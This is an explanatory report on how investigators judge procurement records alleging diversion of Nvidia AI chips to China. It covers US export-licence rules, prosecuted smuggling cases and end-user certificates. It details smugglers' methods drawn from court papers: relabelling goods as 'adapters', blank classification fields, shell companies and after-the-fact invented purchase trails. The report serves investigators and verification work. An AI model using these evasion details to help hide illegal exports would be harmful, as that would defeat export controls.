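# Fabricated procurement trails alleging diversion of AI accelerators

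## What a procurement trail is and what a false one would claim

A procurement trail is the linked records a purchase leaves, from order and payment to shipment, delivery and use. Customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence analysts use these records to work out who bought something and where it went. A fabricated trail consists of false records, or a mix of real and false ones, that lead a reader to believe in a purchase that never happened or to blame the wrong party for one that did. It could, for example, support an accusation that a state has secretly acquired AI accelerators, which are chips built for the calculations used to train and run AI models, such as the H100, H200 and B300 from the American company Nvidia.

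The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful of these chips to China since October 2022. Diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a destination, user or use other than the one declared or permitted, is a real trade. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that, after eleven hours of questioning in Congress, Nvidia's Jensen Huang admitted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said Nvidia had not known. An accusation of diversion is therefore believable before anyone has looked at any documents, which is partly why a forged one would be useful.

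Smugglers also forge documents. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, described a case in which US authorities accuse three business partners of inventing buyers in Thailand for two orders of servers meant for China. They are also accused of faking the end-user certificates, which are signed statements of who will use the goods, with a promise not to pass them on. Both orders fell through, but if the allegation is right, the certificates were false and the plan to divert was real. A false record made to hide a real diversion is a concealing document. An incriminating forgery is a false record made to suggest a diversion that did not happen, or to blame the wrong party for a real one. The two can look identical, so proving that a document is forged does not clear the accused.

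### One lawful sale, record by record

In an imaginary but ordinary sale in December 2026, a Malaysian-owned data-centre company sends an American manufacturer a purchase order for one server with eight H200 chips. The manufacturer confirms the price and delivery date, checks who the buyer is and asks for an end-user certificate. Because sales like this have needed an export licence since late November, the manufacturer applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS grants the licence, perhaps with conditions, and the buyer's bank pays.

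The factory assembles the server and records the serial numbers of the machine and its main parts. The seller then draws up a commercial invoice, which states the price and the parties, and a packing list, which gives the number and weight of the boxes. Next, the exporter or its agent files an export declaration with customs, stating the goods, value, parties and destination. They must file one for every export worth $2,500 or more, and for any export that needs a licence, whatever its value, according to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn case against a New York company owner.

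When the airline takes the crate, it issues an air waybill, which records what the airline received, from whom, and where the crate is going. A shipping line would issue a bill of lading instead. In Malaysia, the buyer or its customs broker files an import declaration. Someone at the data centre signs for the crate, and the engineers who install the server record the installation.

| Record | Who issues it | Who normally keeps a copy |
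|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | Buyer and seller |
| End-user certificate | Buyer or end user | Buyer, seller, often the licensing agency |
| Export licence | BIS | BIS and exporter |
| Payment record | The banks | Both banks, buyer and seller |
| Serial-number record | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Invoice and packing list | Seller | Seller, buyer, freight agent, customs |
| Export declaration | Exporter or its agent | US customs and the filer |
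| Air waybill or bill of lading | Carrier | Carrier, sender and recipient |
| Import declaration | Importer or its broker | Customs at the destination, importer |
| Delivery receipt and installation report | Carrier; installer | Carrier, installer and buyer |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone checking a trail. Only the two parties to the deal hold the purchase order, so a forger who controls one of them, or has invented both, can write whatever order suits the story. An air waybill is harder to make up afterwards because the airline has its own copy. That copy is an independent record, meaning one of the same event kept by a party the suspected forger does not control.

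Even independent records can be wrong, because carriers and customs offices mostly write down what the sender tells them. In the scheme O'Neill alleged, workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming an apparently fake company, SANDKYAN, and the export filings called the goods "adapters" or "contactor controllers", so the official customs records were wrong. A logistics firm in the same case received orders that gave the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions, but not what was on them. The trail of a real diversion can therefore have gaps, and may be less complete than a careful forgery.

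### Licences, control numbers and the rules in December 2026

US law controls exports of AI chips through licensing rather than a blanket ban. BIS sorts controlled goods by their technical characteristics and gives each class an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the ECCN, the destination, the end user and the end use. In O'Neill's affidavit, the H200 baseboard (the circuit board that joins several chips in a server) falls under 4A090.a, one version of the older A100 chip under 3A090.a, and certain Supermicro servers fitted with A100 boards under 5A002.z. All three need a licence for China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Several ECCNs can therefore be correct for what a news report would call "Nvidia chips", and a wrong one could be either a forger's mistake or a clerical error.

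Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse licences to export H200s to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two technical limits. One is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, a score that combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles, and the other is on memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify that there will be enough supply for American customers, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States, and that the buyer screens remote users of the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch before export.

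Because of that last condition, a licensed H200 travels from Taiwan, where TSMC makes it, to China through the United States. Under the same arrangement, eligible chips are subject to a 25 per cent tariff on entering the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The trail therefore includes an import entry, a tariff payment and a laboratory report. Documents showing H200s flown directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen would need explaining, because BIS still presumes that it will refuse licences for exports from third countries.

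A licence also does not show that chips were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) covered licence records released by a House committee, with entries marked "Approved, not shipped". China issues its own import licences case by case, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each Chinese company has to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. According to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export officials treat the Hong Kong stock as already in China, but Chinese import officials do not.

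Even genuine figures about this trade are hard to reconcile. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong cannot simply be that quarter's paid-for deliveries, because $2.4 billion would come to $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. A forger could exploit such confusion by attaching an invented air waybill to a real but unused licence, which would produce a trail that passed its first check.

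The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the next change on 16 November and put it into force three days later. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

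The same rule also covers rented computing power. Before it, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US controls did not stop a foreign data centre from renting out its chips to customers in countries that could not import them freely. Now an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. An H200 has a TPP below 21,000, so exceeding that threshold takes more than 571 of them, or over 70 servers with eight chips each. A Chinese company's bill for rented computing in Malaysia is therefore not evidence that the company ever owned a chip, and whether the rental was lawful depends on its date and size.

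The word "prohibited" has the same dependence on date, destination and licence. The eight-chip server from the imaginary sale could leave the same American factory under quite different rules:

- For the Malaysian-owned buyer, the seller needs a licence. Before 19 November it needed none in practice. A worldwide licensing rule from January 2025 was on the books, but BIS never enforced it. For some goods already on their way, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes a conditional 30-day grace period.
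- For an American company's data centre in the same Malaysian town, the new country requirement does not apply, provided the exporter reports the sale.
- For the Malaysian branch of a Chinese company, BIS presumes refusal. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department had left an opening for such sales from May 2025 and closed it with guidance about a year later; how many chips went through in between is unclear.
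- For an approved buyer in Shenzhen, BIS decides case by case.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) described a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, neither of which required a licence at the time. The papers looked valid when the goods left, but prosecutors said the exports were unlawful because the goods were really bound for China.

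Two parts of these rules depend on quantity, the half-of-US-shipments condition and the 12 million TPP threshold, but neither limits what a state may own. BIS cites a domestic statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as its authority, and the duties fall on exporters and data centres. Under these rules, accusing a state of holding a "prohibited quantity" of AI chips amounts to saying that somebody exported chips without a licence or outside the terms of one. An accuser alleging that the state broke an international cap would have to name the treaty that sets one.

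### Authentic, true, and an act of the state

Suppose a journalist obtains an export declaration for a crate of "adapter modules" sent from New Jersey to Hong Kong, along with a claim that the Chinese government was buying AI chips. The journalist would need to check whether the document is authentic (meaning that the exporter named on it filed it), whether its contents are true, and whether the buyer was acting for the state.

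O'Neill alleged that the exporters filed such declarations and that the declarations misdescribed Nvidia hardware. The organisers O'Neill identified were employees of a technology company in Shenzhen and an affiliated logistics company in Hong Kong. These facts do not show that the purchases were acts of the Chinese government, because the legal rules of attribution require more than a company's location.

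A forged document can also be entirely accurate. An employee who cannot get the original order out of the office might retype it on copied letterhead and pass the copy off as the original. Someone who exposes the forgery learns something about the source but very little about the chips.

Once a trail looks suspicious, it allows three explanations:

1. Chips really went to the accused state. Any false papers in the trail are concealing documents.
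2. Nobody diverted anything, and the trail is an incriminating forgery from end to end.
3. Chips really went astray, but to someone else, under papers that name the accused.

Checking whether any chips are missing can distinguish an invented diversion from a real one, but it cannot show whether the chips went to the accused or to a third party. In both of those cases, a manufacturer could confirm that real servers left the factory and never reached their declared user. A trail can also point to the wrong country without anyone intending it to. Gerut cites a 2024 US Senate subcommittee report which found that American technology often reaches Russian weapons through Chinese smuggling networks. An investigator who traced one of those shipments only as far as the Chinese middleman would blame the wrong country, even though nobody had forged the papers for that purpose. A dossier can also combine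 genuine and forged evidence, such as nine sound records of a real diversion and one forgery that links it to a government.

Several parties would have a reason to fabricate a trail. A rival government might want sanctions on the accused, or an excuse for its own chip purchases. The November rule also creates a reason to implicate third countries. BIS says it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and blacklisting of foreign companies where a country tolerates evasion, so a forged trail through Malaysia could hurt Malaysia as much as China. A company might want a competitor cut off from supply. Brokers and informants sell documents for money, and buyers want documents that confirm what they already suspect. A smuggler may want investigators to look elsewhere. The accused state could plant a clumsy forgery among true reports, so that its exposure discredits the rest. These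 motives are inferred from incentives and don't show how often anyone acts on them.

The five chip prosecutions that EconoTimes summarised all concern alleged attempts to get real equipment into China, and prosecutors do not accuse anyone in them of inventing a diversion to incriminate a state. This is weak evidence that such fabrication does not happen, because US prosecutors go after smugglers, and a foreign government that thought it had been framed would be unlikely to complain to them. The cases can still show what false chip paperwork looks like when the chips are real. The closest cases of forgery meant to incriminate are older accusations between states over other goods.

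## Shipping papers, invoices and shell companies in prosecuted chip-smuggling cases

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation based in Houston, produced an unusually detailed public record of how Nvidia chips bound for China moved under false papers. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Hsu therefore admitted the facts in his plea agreement, but they were not tested at trial.

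The cases against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, are less settled. Both men had pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial when Eliot Chen of The Wire China wrote about the case in early 2026. The cases rest on affidavits, in which an agent swears to enough evidence to justify an arrest, so the agents' claims about the two men and their associates are still allegations.

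### Two orders from Lenovo

Hsu was a straw buyer, someone who buys in their own name for a hidden customer. The Wire China, citing the plea agreement, reported that Hao Global initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips for about $160 million from Lenovo, which sells servers and data-centre equipment. The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards, for a total of $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

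The court documents contain no sign that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo described the deal as a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. Lenovo's records of the sale could therefore be authentic and complete but still name the wrong user.

On 15 January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on the next order. The $55.6 million order was for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents stopped the shipment in Atlanta in February, and CyberScoop reported that its shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods.

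The headline figures are easy to misuse, even in a case with a guilty plea. If each board in the first order carried eight chips, the two orders total 2,880 chips and $66.4 million, well short of the headline 7,000 chips and $160 million. The Department of Justice applies the $160 million figure to attempted as well as completed exports, so it would be wrong to cite it as the value of chips that reached China.

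The price per chip is consistent, at roughly $23,000 in both orders and in the overall total. A very different price in another order would need explaining, but a plausible price is little evidence that the order is real, because anyone can work one out from press reports.

Prosecutors said that more than $50 million in wire transfers to Hsu and Hao Global originated in China. CyberScoop reported that Chinese money reached Hsu through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore. An investigator who saw only the last transfer would have placed the customer in one of those three countries.

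### "Adapters" for an address near Toronto airport

After the Atlanta seizure, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. There, according to O'Neill, workers hired by Gong covered Nvidia's labels with the SANDKYAN ones. Gong allegedly organised them through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025, members discussed how big a label had to be to hide both the barcode and the trademark, and that evening one reported finishing all 60 units.

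The companion affidavit, the *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan by Fox (2025), another BIS agent, also covers the export filings. From 12 March until at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company filed declarations for an "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board". The declarations listed the goods as needing no licence, and the field for the export control number (ECCN) was blank on every one. The final destination was an air-freight facility near Toronto's international airport.

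That destination is odd in itself, because cargo changes hands at an air-freight facility and nobody would normally install a server there. Both agents wrote that, in their experience, smugglers leave the field blank to hide what they are shipping. Neither gave a figure for how often honest exporters leave it blank, so there is no way to tell how much more common it is among smugglers.

The filings listed a Colorado company as the American party to the sale. When agents visited its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. They also found no valid bank account or business activity for it. The contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen.

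Agents also reviewed the shipping company's bills of lading for 11 to 16 March. One covered three pallets of "adapter groups" and listed a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. The Wire China has since identified that company as Fortune Global. The accompanying papers described 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group", which the Colorado company had supposedly sold to the Hong Kong company.

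The agents believe these pallets held Nvidia chips, but the goods were gone, so the agents inferred this from the matching false description. The inference is reasonable, though the evidence is weaker than for the boxes they later opened.

### How the agents joined the records

On 10 May 2025, a representative of the warehouse company that handled the goods in New Jersey told agents that 14 pallets were in the building and 26 more were on the way. The representative also gave them delivery orders with reference numbers that began with "SD" and photographs of people working on Nvidia boards.

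The same kind of number appeared in the group chat. On 29 April a member posted a photograph of a table with two "SD" numbers, the quantities, and the dates for arrival and labelling, and Gong posted the address of a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey. The match connected a private conversation to business records that an outside company had kept for its own purposes.

On 12 May an undercover agent went to the Secaucus warehouse and watched two men cover Nvidia labels. One of them said this was for "export purposes". The next day agents found the finished boxes marked "Adapter Group", a phrase that had appeared in customs filings since March, and took the goods away.

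The alleged smugglers thought that the undercover agent had stolen them. One offered $1 million for their return, on condition that a team could inspect them first, and Yuan allegedly organised the six inspectors. They arrived on 27 May with an inventory, which can be set beside the list of goods that BIS detained:

| Inspectors' inventory | Goods BIS detained |
|---|---|
| 91 H200 baseboards | 91 H200 baseboards |
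| 43 A100 modules | 20 A100 baseboards and 23 Nvidia baseboards of unknown model |
| 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards | 31 Supermicro servers |
| 14 cards | 14 boxes of 10 H200s |

The two lists use different names for the goods, but the quantities match on every line. Somebody on the buyers' side evidently knew what was inside the boxes marked as adapters, and BIS valued the contents at about $30.3 million. The match between the lists may be the hardest link in the case to fake, because the government had the goods.

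The man negotiating the ransom said that a US company would send the money, and he asked the undercover agent for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment. The $1 million arrived. If the agent supplied the invoice, an auditor could later have found a real bank transfer that matched it, even though the sale never happened.

An employee at Yuan's company was helping the agents while seeking permanent residency in the United States. A defence lawyer might raise this, although Fox wrote that the help was not in exchange for money or leniency. Physical evidence supported much of what the employee said. In late May the employee photographed boxes of Nvidia chips in the company's office, peeled off the labels as instructed and gave the labels to the agents, who then tracked the boxes to another warehouse in New Jersey.

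That shipment's papers changed within days. On 3 June the packing slip listed the buyer as a company in Germany, which a member of the network had registered using a Chinese passport. After agents visited the warehouse, new papers appeared for a flight to Taiwan, listing a different shipper and describing the goods as "PCIE Modules", a general term for plug-in computer parts. The quantity stayed at 85, and when agents opened the boxes on 10 June, they counted 85 A100 chips, worth about $663,000.

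### A purchase history written after the seizure

Once the smugglers knew BIS had the $30 million of goods, they needed a lawful explanation for them. The messages Fox quoted show people allegedly trying to make up a procurement trail for chips that already existed.

On 5 June 2025 a senior employee of Yuan's parent company circulated a document setting out possible supply chains. In one, a Singapore company bought the goods from an American supplier and sold them to a second Colorado company, which leased them to Yuan's firm. A document posted the next day listed the unsolved problems. The writers had not decided which company to name as the seller to Yuan's firm. They described the second Colorado company as a shell that could not withstand close scrutiny, and worried that naming the Singapore company would lead investigators to its bank records. Someone would also have to write the letters,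 contracts and invoices that a real sale would have produced, because the three companies had never exchanged any.

According to Fox, Yuan pointed out in a voice message on 7 June that the dates on some documents would be wrong if his company became the customer, and asked whether the manipulation would not be "quite obvious".

These papers were meant to conceal a diversion, but someone inventing a diversion would face much the same problem. Each false document has to agree with records that other people made earlier, for other reasons. The group could rewrite its own invoices, but not the warehouse's arrival dates or the banks' transfer records. Someone forging evidence of a diversion has one advantage, because they can choose when to release the papers, whereas Yuan's associates had to answer BIS within days of losing the goods.

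### The Australian invoice

When agents searched the New Jersey warehouse in May, they found almost no paperwork. Two bills of lading in discarded packaging showed deliveries from a Massachusetts retailer. An invoice on a single pallet recorded an Australian company's purchase of 100 H200s from a US supplier and listed Australia as the final destination.

An investigator with only that page would probably have concluded that an American supplier was making an ordinary sale to a customer in a friendly country. Nothing in the agents' description of the page suggests a connection to China, relabelling, or even New Jersey.

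An informant could have offered the same page as proof that Australia was secretly stockpiling AI chips. The product is real, and the quantity, about a dozen servers' worth, is believable. Checking with the supplier might have made the mistake worse, because if it had sold 100 chips to a customer that gave an Australian name, it could honestly have confirmed the sale.

Knowing where the page was found changes its meaning, but it still leaves several possibilities:

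- The Australian company was a real customer, and someone rerouted its chips.
- It was a straw buyer, as Hao Global was.
- Someone used its name without its knowledge.
- The invoice belonged to an earlier, unrelated delivery and stayed with the packaging.

Neither Fox nor O'Neill said whether the company existed, whether anyone had contacted it, or whether the supplier had issued the invoice. One clue is in the document that Yuan's associates posted on 6 June, which describes "100x H200 cards" among the detained goods as belonging to another owner and the group as unable to explain their purchase. The number matches the invoice, but Fox did not connect the two. The goods BIS detained included 14 boxes of ten H200s, which would make 140, but the inspectors' inventory listed "14 cards".

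Most likely, a second smuggling customer was using the same warehouse, with Australia as a cover story, because the cards were in a building where people were disguising Nvidia products for export. But this is a guess based on the cards' location, and it does not show whether anyone in Australia knew about it. To settle this, an investigator would need to find out who paid the supplier, where the supplier delivered the chips, and whether the Australian company was expecting them.

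The invoice is less of an oddity when set beside the network's other papers, which pointed almost everywhere except China:

| Goods | Destination or user on the papers | What happened to the goods |
|---|---|---|
| 60 H100 baseboards, October 2024 | A user in the United States | They reached Hong Kong through Singapore |
| Baseboards from the second Lenovo order, February 2025 | An AI company in Thailand | BIS detained them in Atlanta |
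| "Adapters", March to May 2025 | A freight facility near Toronto airport | Agents believe they went on to Hong Kong |
| 85 A100s, June 2025 | A company in Germany, then one in Taiwan | BIS detained them before export |
| 100 H200s on the pallet invoice | An Australian company | Unknown |

A dishonest accuser could build a case against the wrong country without forging anything, simply by choosing which of these records to release.

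### Tampa and Los Angeles

Prosecutors describe a simpler scheme in Tampa, Florida, where they charged four people over exports through a company called Janford Realtor. The Department of Justice said two of the four were US citizens and two were Chinese nationals, all living in the United States. The charges include conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and money laundering, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. The Edge Singapore reports that, according to prosecutors, the group sent 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped two more shipments.

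According to the local US attorney, Greg Kehoe, the mismatch between Janford's name and its trade gave the firm away. FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that Kehoe called the firm "a complete front" that did no property business, and asked why a Tampa realty company was sending chips to Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say the recipients there were also fronts.

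An earlier case in Los Angeles involved a company called ALX Solutions. The Department of Justice charged two Chinese nationals, Geng and Yang, and said the company had started up shortly after the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the chips involved. It cited export records, business records and company websites as evidence of a shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 earlier ones, all to freight and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Prosecutors allege that the December shipment was falsely labelled and contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. Neither defendant had entered a plea when PC Gamer covered the case.

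### The charges against Greg Lui

On 29 September 2026 a federal grand jury in Los Angeles indicted Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others sent more than $300 million in servers to China through countries including Malaysia and Singapore, after telling American manufacturers that the equipment was for permitted users.

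*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), a local news report, describes one transaction in detail. In January 2024, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million (roughly $281,000 each) and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. In March, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian government official by email that the servers had gone on to a buyer based in China.

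In Gatekeeper, Gong's workers allegedly disguised the goods, whereas in this transaction the packing list apparently described them correctly and the lie was about who would end up with them. The Department of Justice makes a similar allegation in the Super Micro case, where it says false records named a pass-through company as the end user. An accurate packing list is therefore little evidence that the buyer was genuine.

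*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) also reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024. Those payments match the declared destination and do not point to China either. In the account of the 27 servers, the step from Malaysia to China depends heavily on the email, which is also the easiest item for an outsider to make up. A copy from the official's own mailbox would be much stronger evidence than a printout from an informant.

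In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, alleged that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government". But nothing in the account of the 27 servers shows that their China-based buyer was acting for the state.

### Telling a shell from a small company

Investigators in these cases checked in several ways whether a company did real business. Visiting the address helped in Colorado, but many small, honest firms rent desks in co-working spaces. The missing bank account is better evidence, because a company that has supposedly sold pallets of electronics must have received money somewhere, though agents can miss an account abroad.

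A company's founding date is weaker evidence of smuggling, because new export rules create openings for honest traders as well as smugglers, and both may set up companies soon afterwards. A mismatch between a company's stated trade and its shipments, as at Janford, is a good reason to ask questions, though a smuggler can avoid it by choosing a company name that fits the goods. Gong's company did IT work for internet cafés, supermarkets and karaoke businesses, according to The Wire China, so a computer shipment would not have looked out of place.

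Apparent business activity can also be misleading. The second Colorado company, which Yuan's associates privately called a shell, sent the warehouse owner a legal demand for the missing goods. A man who introduced himself as its lawyer waited outside the building during the inspection and gave an agent a business card. The associates also discussed building the company a simple website.

On paper, one person owns all of Fortune Global, but The Wire China found two links to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen. Fortune Global's website was registered with a Shengda email address, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. The supplier's statement is stronger evidence because the supplier made it for its own reporting, before anyone was asking about smuggled chips. The website registration could have an innocent explanation, such as one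 company setting up a site for another.

A company can also look like a shell and still be licensed to buy chips. Two Chinese firms hold US licences for H200s even though their offices were empty. An investigator who visited either office would have had good reason to suspect a front, but a purchase within the terms of the firm's licence would have been lawful. The empty offices still leave doubt about who would really use the chips, and the licences don't resolve it. If a forger attached an invented deal to such a firm's licence, the empty office would make the story more convincing.

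### What a forger could copy from the court papers

Some features recur across the four prosecutions. A company with no obvious use for the chips buys or ships them, or a buyer names a false user. The goods go through a third country. Usually only one or two details are false, such as the description of the goods or the name of the user, while the quantities are roughly accurate, probably because carriers and customers need to know how many boxes to expect.

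Real procurement trails also contain contradictions. In the Gatekeeper chat, one proposed label gave the origin of the "adapters" as China, but the boxes that agents saw five days later were marked "Made in Taiwan". The number of H200 cards is 14, 100 or 140, depending on the list. Contradictions like these could easily make an analyst suspect a forgery, but in this case agents saw the hardware themselves.

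These features all come from schemes that were caught. Smugglers who were never caught may keep much better papers, so a neat trail does not prove that the shipments were legal or that the trail was fabricated.

Almost everything distinctive about the documents is now public, because the affidavits reproduce the false product names, the routes, the label photographs and the type of company involved. Evidence favours a real diversion over an invented one only if it is more likely to appear in a real case. A resemblance to the Gatekeeper case is about as likely in a forgery by someone who has read the court file, so a blank ECCN field or a co-working address in a leaked document should count for very little.

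The evidence that decided the case is much harder to fake. A forger can print an export declaration but cannot enter a backdated one in the US customs system, although most outsiders cannot check because those filings are confidential. The warehouse's delivery orders, the banks' transfer records and the peeled-off labels were all held by different parties. Most importantly, the agents had the chips themselves, and there are none to seize when a diversion is invented.

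The date of a record can also help show whether it is genuine. When agents searched public sources for "SANDKYAN" in 2025, they found no such brand or company, so few people outside the scheme knew the name then. Anyone could have used it after prosecutors announced the case on 8 December 2025. A shipping record containing the name would be strong evidence of a link to the network if a carrier could show that it had held the record since spring 2025. If the same record first surfaced in 2026 from an anonymous source, it would not establish a link, because its author could have taken the name from the news.

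## End-user certificates and staged inspections

Hsu could buy chips from Lenovo because he lied about who would use them, and Lui is accused of lying to manufacturers in the same way. The end-user certificate is supposed to prevent this, but it is signed before the goods leave, so it is only a promise about who will use them. Even an authentic certificate from a real company can be worthless.

### What a certificate contains and who signs it

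In 2004, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed on what an end-user certificate for arms sales should contain. The certificate should identify the exporter and the end user, describe the goods and their quantity, refer to the contract, and state the final destination and intended use. It should also include the date and the signer's name, position and signature. The signer usually promises not to re-export the goods without the exporting state's consent.

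The end user of a weapon is normally a government, so an official in a defence or interior ministry signs the end-user certificate. AI servers mostly go to companies, so a company officer signs instead, often on the seller's own form. If the sale needs no export licence, that form may never leave the seller's files.

For many licensed exports to China, US rules also require an End-User Statement from the Chinese Ministry of Commerce. The stamp on it means that the ministry processed the statement for a Chinese importer, which may well be a private company, and doesn't make the ministry the buyer.

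An exporting state can check a certificate by asking the government or company named on it. For a government certificate, the useful questions are whether the ministry issued it, whether the signer had the authority to sign, and whether the goods and quantities are correct. Officials should look up the ministry's contact details independently, because a forger can print a false telephone number on the certificate.

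The exporting state can also send officials to visit the company. BIS can visit before it grants a licence (a pre-licence check) or after the goods arrive (a post-shipment verification). Its officers at US embassies carry out many of these visits, and in China they need the Commerce Ministry's agreement. If BIS cannot complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes further exports to it harder. A listing means BIS could not confirm the company was a genuine user, so citing one as a finding of diversion would be a mistake.

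### Proof that the goods arrived

During the Cold War, Western states that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc used a system that relied less on the buyer's word. It worked in four steps:

1. The importer told its own government what it planned to buy and promised not to send the goods elsewhere without permission.
2. That government issued an import certificate, which the importer sent to the exporter.
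3. The exporter submitted the certificate with its application for an export licence.
4. Once the goods had arrived, the importing government issued a delivery verification, and the exporter passed it to the licensing authority.

The importing government therefore had a record of the deal before the goods left and another after they arrived. A smuggler who diverted the cargo would have no genuine delivery verification, and a call to the office that had supposedly issued it could expose a forged one. BIS stopped requiring these papers for most goods in the 2010s, though some trading centres, including Singapore, kept issuing them.

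A delivery verification confirms only that goods reached their declared country. It would have detected a shipment that never arrived, but not one that cleared customs and left again a week later.

### A Nigerian certificate for weapons sent to Liberia

In October 2002, a panel of experts appointed by the UN Security Council reported that six flights had carried about 200 tonnes of weapons and ammunition from Belgrade to Liberia that summer, when Liberia was under a UN arms embargo. The exporter's paperwork included an end-user certificate from Nigeria's Ministry of Defence, which made the shipments look like a legal sale to Nigeria, which was free to buy arms.

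The panel asked the Nigerian authorities, who said the certificate was a forgery. Nigeria had an obvious reason to deny any part in breaking an embargo, so its answer alone would have been weak evidence. But the planes had landed in Liberia, which fitted Nigeria's answer much better than it fitted the certificate. The authorities in Belgrade could have asked Nigeria the same question before the first flight.

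The forgers wanted to hide that the arms were going to Liberia, and had no evident interest in getting Nigeria into trouble. But anyone who saw only the certificate would have believed that Nigeria was buying 200 tonnes of arms.

Checking a certificate with its issuer does not expose diversion when the issuer is part of the deal. An earlier UN panel report, from 2001, described a certificate for five million rounds of ammunition that Robert Gueï, then the military ruler of Ivory Coast, really had signed. Some of the ammunition went on to Liberia. Gueï's office would have confirmed by phone that the certificate was authentic, and the exporter would still have been deceived about the ammunition's destination.

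### Super Micro and Company-1

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men over sales by the American server maker Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and Sun has pleaded guilty.

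The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. A Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and they then went to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

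Most of the ordinary records of these sales would have been authentic. Company-1 did order the servers, and *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, reports that the payments passed through financial institutions in New York. The servers reached Southeast Asia, so a delivery verification would have been accurate. Prosecutors allege that the false claim was that Company-1 would use the servers.

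The false end-use records were meant first for Super Micro's own compliance staff, who had to approve the sales. If Company-1 was in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, the exporter did not in practice need a licence at that time, so no government would have had to examine the certificate before the servers left.

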